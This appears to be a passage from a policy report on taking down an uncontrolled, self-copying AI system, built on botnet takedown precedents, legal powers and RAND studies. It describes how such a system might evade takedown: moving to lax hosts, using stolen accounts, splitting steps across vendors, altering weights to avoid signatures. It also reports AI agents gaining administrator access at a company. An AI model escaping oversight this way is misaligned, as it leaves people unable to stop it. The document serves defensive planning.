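This situation most resembles Avalanche, whose administrators rented servers from many companies. Abuse notices took most of those servers offline, and cloud providers can also suspend accounts under their own terms of service. An AI system that lost its accounts would look for hosts that do little vetting. Some would probably accept it, since Virtualine offered to move a customer's server whenever police asked about it. However, bulletproof hosts may have few of the chips that large models need, which would force the system to return to companies that check who their customers are.

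Payment seizure should work better against an uncontrolled AI system than against botnets. Emotet's operators spent about $20,000 a month on infrastructure, a small part of the money they moved. Renting advanced chips for many copies of a large model could cost far more. Companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies, such as Tether, can freeze the coins at a given address. Police can seize bitcoin only with the wallet's private keys, but an AI system might keep those on a rented server that the host can copy. Neither freezing nor seizing funds helps if the system uses stolen accounts, as the thieves in the Azure OpenAI case did.

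The hosts would have to act at about the same time, or the remaining copies could rent replacements for the lost ones. This would be difficult to coordinate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI attacks to spread their steps across several models, vendors and platforms, so each company might see only a few harmless-looking requests.

### On hacked computers

An AI system could use each hacked computer to run a small program that gets instructions from a model elsewhere, or to run the model itself. Ukraine's computer emergency team documented the first method in June 2025, when Russian state-sponsored hackers used LAMEHUG, malware that got attack commands from a language model as it ran. The model's host can stop such an attack by refusing the requests, much as police stop a botnet by seizing its control server. But the host has to recognize the requests first, and the attackers can switch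 to another model.

If the hacked computers run the model themselves, defenders face something closer to a peer-to-peer botnet. Defenders could isolate the machines in Sality, one such botnet, because the network did not check who joined it. An AI system that writes its own code might add such checks.

An uncontrolled AI system might also create many versions of itself. Sality had only two networks, with incompatible protocols and different encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). A CrowdStrike researcher still called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted, The Record reported. An AI system whose copies each changed their own code could require far more work.

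The FBI's uninstaller used Qakbot's own shutdown command. An AI model has no such command unless somebody built one into the software that runs it. Defenders could search for the model's weights instead. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, and unaltered copies are identical, so security software could recognize them by a signature. Signatures are less reliable against malware such as Emotet, which kept changing its code, as Eurojust pointed out. Compressing or retraining the weights would also change their signature, but such large files would still be hard to hide.

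A takedown may also stop one function and leave the rest running. In 2017, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the ransomware worm WannaCry from encrypting more files by registering a domain name that it checked before it started. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his website in September 2026 under the name MalwareTech, he notes that the worm is still spreading.

### As copies of published weights

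Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no takedown can recall them. Courts could order websites to remove the files, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. Each running copy is still on a machine that someone owns, rents or has hacked, so police can use the methods for those situations against it. But stopping one copy does not prevent someone else from starting another.

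The same thing happens when malware's source code becomes public. The creators of Mirai, which takes over cameras and routers, published its code in 2016 and pleaded guilty in a US court the following year. Hutchins still lists Mirai botnets among the sources of automated attacks on any new server.

Removing published models would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on one to analyze the July attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are more worried about an attacker running such a model on private machines, where no AI company or cloud host can intervene. Police can still search the premises and arrest the attacker, provided they can find that person and the country cooperates.

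### How long would a takedown take?

Police and their partners spent years on the main botnet cases:

| Target | Start | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | German investigation, 2012 | November 2016 | About 4 years |
| Emotet | German investigation, August 2018 | January 2021 | 29 months |
| Qakbot | FBI investigation, 2011 | August 2023 | About 12 years |
| Sality | Europol support, 2017 | August 2026 | About 9 years |

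Operation Endgame also took time to prepare. Eurojust had supported it since 2022, two years before the first public action.

These periods overstate how long an emergency takedown would take. The police wanted to arrest the operators as well as stop the malware, so they often kept watching before they acted. Some of the cases were also low priorities for years. The FBI began sending out its Qakbot uninstaller nine days after building it, but that speed was possible only because the FBI already had the keys.

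To see what such delays could mean for an AI system that copies itself, suppose that 100 copies are running when the police discover it and that the number doubles every week while they seek orders.

| Delay | A procedure that takes this long | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | From the Qakbot warrant to the first uninstaller | About 150 |
| 10 days | A provider's normal deadline for an EU order to hand over data | About 270 |
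| 120 days | The normal deadlines for a European Investigation Order | About 14 million |
| 26 weeks | A fast answer to a mutual legal assistance request, as of 2014 | About 6.7 billion |

The system would run out of suitable computers long before it reached the last two figures, so ordinary requests between states would be answered only after it had spread as far as it could. If the number of copies doubled every month instead, there would be about 6,400 after six months, and the older procedures might still be useful. Nobody has observed an AI system spreading this way on its own, so the true rate is unknown.

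Fast growth also makes a partial takedown less valuable. If police removed 90% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every week, the system would regain its former size in a little over three weeks. To shrink it for good, they would have to remove more than half of the copies every week.

### Is speed really new?

Hutchins argues that talk of attacks at "machine speed" is mostly marketing, since malware has spread by itself for decades. SQL Slammer, a worm released in 2003, doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes, before any court could have issued an order. Defenders contained it by filtering its traffic and patching the flaw it exploited.

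Slammer could spread so fast partly because it was only 376 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is more than two billion times larger. Copying it over a 100-megabit connection would take about 22 hours, and an ordinary home computer could not run it. Large AI systems would therefore probably spread much more slowly than the fastest worms, but still possibly too fast to be stopped by a request that takes months. Smaller models could spread faster but would be less capable.

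Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that worms and botnets do the same thing on every machine, so one patch or signature can stop them everywhere. They say agents that adapt at each step could need a different response on each network, and would be able to attack thousands of targets at once.

Hutchins thinks ordinary defenses still work, but he says many companies detect break-ins and then take too long to act. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, to get from their first foothold in a network to another machine or to greater privileges. Hutchins recommends protecting stored passwords, giving each computer its own administrator password, preventing machines from connecting to one another unless they need to, and having security software automatically isolate any computer where it detects password theft. These steps work against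 both human and AI attackers. Hugging Face's response in July was also conventional, and included closing flaws and replacing stolen passwords.

Hutchins's evidence that AI attackers are weak is less convincing. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending it. He puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough for a criminal to hire several people. That gives criminals a good reason not to switch to AI yet, but an AI system running on stolen computing power wouldn't pay that cost. OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access at a real company two months before he wrote. He concedes that widespread use of capable AI by attackers could defeat security services that rely on AI analysts, and promises to raise the alarm if major AI attacks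 begin.

### Detection comes first, but somebody has to act on it

Mittelsteadt and colleagues sort the defenses against AI attackers into four layers: delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, defending targets, detecting attacks and disrupting the attackers. They would prioritize detection, because nobody can take down a system they have not found. Governments also lack data on how common such attacks are.

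They propose several ways to improve detection:

- **Agent identifiers.** AI agents would carry credentials that are hard to forge when they contact critical infrastructure, such as power or water companies. An uncontrolled system might have no credentials or steal some, so this helps most where operators refuse agents without them.
- **Honeypots for agents.** Decoy systems would attract AI attackers and record how they behave. Honeypots have already given researchers much of their data on denial-of-service attacks, and they can detect copies that no AI company hosts.
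- **Faster sorting of alerts.** Security teams would use AI to deal with large numbers of alerts. Hutchins doubts that this helps much when companies take half an hour or more to act on an alert.
- **Shared reporting.** AI companies would describe threats in a common format and pass them to an international exchange, which could also coordinate takedowns.

The argument for detection is strong. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations, with AI carrying out 80% to 90% of the campaign. But Anthropic could see the activity because the group was using its service. The detection proposals are mostly untested, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody knows yet what signs such agents leave.

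The 2026 incidents also show that detection helps only if the alert reaches someone who has the authority to stop the system and is willing to use it. OpenAI had an alert about its agents on 27 June and let the test continue.

### What could a court authorize if nobody committed a crime?

Rule 41(b)(6)(B), the US warrant rule for botnets, requires that agents be investigating computer damage and that the computers involved have been damaged without authorization. It therefore best fits copies of an AI system on hacked computers. It does not fit copies in rented accounts, because nobody has damaged those machines, but agents could serve an ordinary warrant on the hosting company.

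All these warrants depend on a suspected crime, and there may be no crime if an AI system broke into computers without anyone intending it. This might not matter in the first days, because agents need only probable cause and a criminal could well be behind the attack. But if later evidence showed that nobody had directed the system, a judge might refuse the next application even though the danger had grown.

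The government's civil injunctions have a similar gap, since the statutes refer to a "person" committing fraud or illegal interception, and an AI system is not a person. A victim could instead sue the developer for negligence and ask the court to order the developer to stop the system. That could work when the developer is known and still has access to the system. The judge should hear from the developer before issuing the order if possible, to avoid a repeat of the No-IP case.

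The German law goes further, but under the federal government's bill, police can act only against a danger from an attack that fulfills one of seven listed offenses, such as spying on data or computer sabotage. German criminal law generally punishes these only when they are intentional. But police law aims to prevent harm, and officers may act against a danger that is nobody's fault. A court could therefore decide that an attack by an AI system qualifies if it does what the offense describes, but the law is too new for a ruling.

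Several of its powers would work against an AI system. Police could forbid a company to operate the servers the system runs on, although a fine of up to 500,000 euros would hardly deter a large AI developer. They may act even when this unavoidably affects third parties, such as other customers on the same cloud servers. The strict rules for private systems protect computers that could reveal a person's private life, so they would rarely cover a data center machine that only runs a model.

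German lawmakers had AI at least partly in mind when they passed the law. Daniela Ludwig, a junior interior minister, said AI made weaknesses quicker to find and easier to attack, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*. The law also lets police disable servers abroad, Krone's *Cyberangriffe* reports, but Germany cannot consent on the other country's behalf.

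If no one has committed an offense, the owner's permission is the safest legal basis for acting. Developers can stop their own models, hosts can close accounts, and victims can let police clean their computers. Asking victims one by one has limits, and the FBI removed the Coreflood malware from only 19,000 computers that way. Emergency powers are less certain. The US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but no court has decided how that would apply to the internet or an AI system.

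### Extreme options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case. An AI system that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world threatens a catastrophe, and the United States has to act alone and quickly. Vermeer examines three options and finds serious problems with each.

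One method is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. By one estimate, a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and the large data centers that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded. The attack could also destroy the power grid that people would need to recover, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

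Another method is to shut down the internet. The domain name system is the easiest part to target because its 13 root servers are run by 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. If the servers were shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI system could use IP addresses instead, as Emotet did. Disrupting the routes between networks would require control of most of the largest providers, many of them abroad. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. Each of these methods might contain the system without removing it, and would harm hospitals, banks and utilities. Police would also lose the sinkholes, warnings and update channels that they use in an ordinary takedown.

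The last option is to release other AI programs against the system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the system needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete it. He thinks these are relatively more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. Programs capable of defeating the system might also escape human control.

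The Welchia worm is a discouraging precedent for a hunter/killer program. Somebody released it in August 2003 to remove another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and install Microsoft's patch. It searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks, including one belonging to the US Navy. The FBI sent its Qakbot uninstallers only to computers already in the botnet, which kept them from spreading further. A hunter/killer program would have to break into computers on its own and in every country, so it would raise much more serious sovereignty objections than uninstallers do.

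Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable against a system that is already everywhere, and that governments should plan together beforehand and focus on prevention. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to a data center, which he suggests would be better when the targets are known.

### What governments and companies could prepare

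In 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which a total of 50 officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. They responded to a simulated cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if they blamed China, but wanted China's help with containment if they blamed an AI system. Many thought the United States lacked the means to respond effectively, including a plan and a way to shut down selected machines.

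The exercises show only what experienced people thought they would need, not whether it would work. But the players identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Orders drafted for those steps would be useful even if investigators later changed their minds about the attacker.

The botnet cases suggest four things to have ready:

1. **Contacts who answer.** Conficker's defenders had to recruit registries around the world in a hurry, and OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public. AI developers, cloud hosts, chip owners and national response teams need named people who can be reached at night and can order a shutdown.
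2. **Draft orders.** Prosecutors can write the standard parts of a warrant or a request to a host in advance, and check them with colleagues abroad, as the Frankfurt prosecutors did for Emotet. An order should also cover servers that investigators find later, or the system could outrun it by moving.
3. **Tested tools.** Microsoft's servers failed under the load in the No-IP case, and the FBI's uninstaller would have crashed on some older computers. Developers could practice shutting down every copy of a model and keep signatures of its weights for security companies. Outside experts should check any file that police intend to send to victims.
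4. **Consent for changing computers abroad.** Few countries took part in the PlugX cleanup, even though there was no need for secrecy. Governments could decide in advance whether they would allow foreign police to redirect traffic, disable a program or delete it on computers in their territory, and how soon they must be told. Where a government has not agreed, police could redirect the traffic and leave the computers unchanged.

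Governments would be more likely to consent in advance if the permission were narrow. A government might let foreign police stop a program that is copying itself, but not let them read files. It could also require a report within hours and end the permission after a fixed period. States that distrust one another may refuse even this, and an AI system could keep running on computers in their territory. The agreement would therefore be most useful if it included the countries with the most machines able to run large models.
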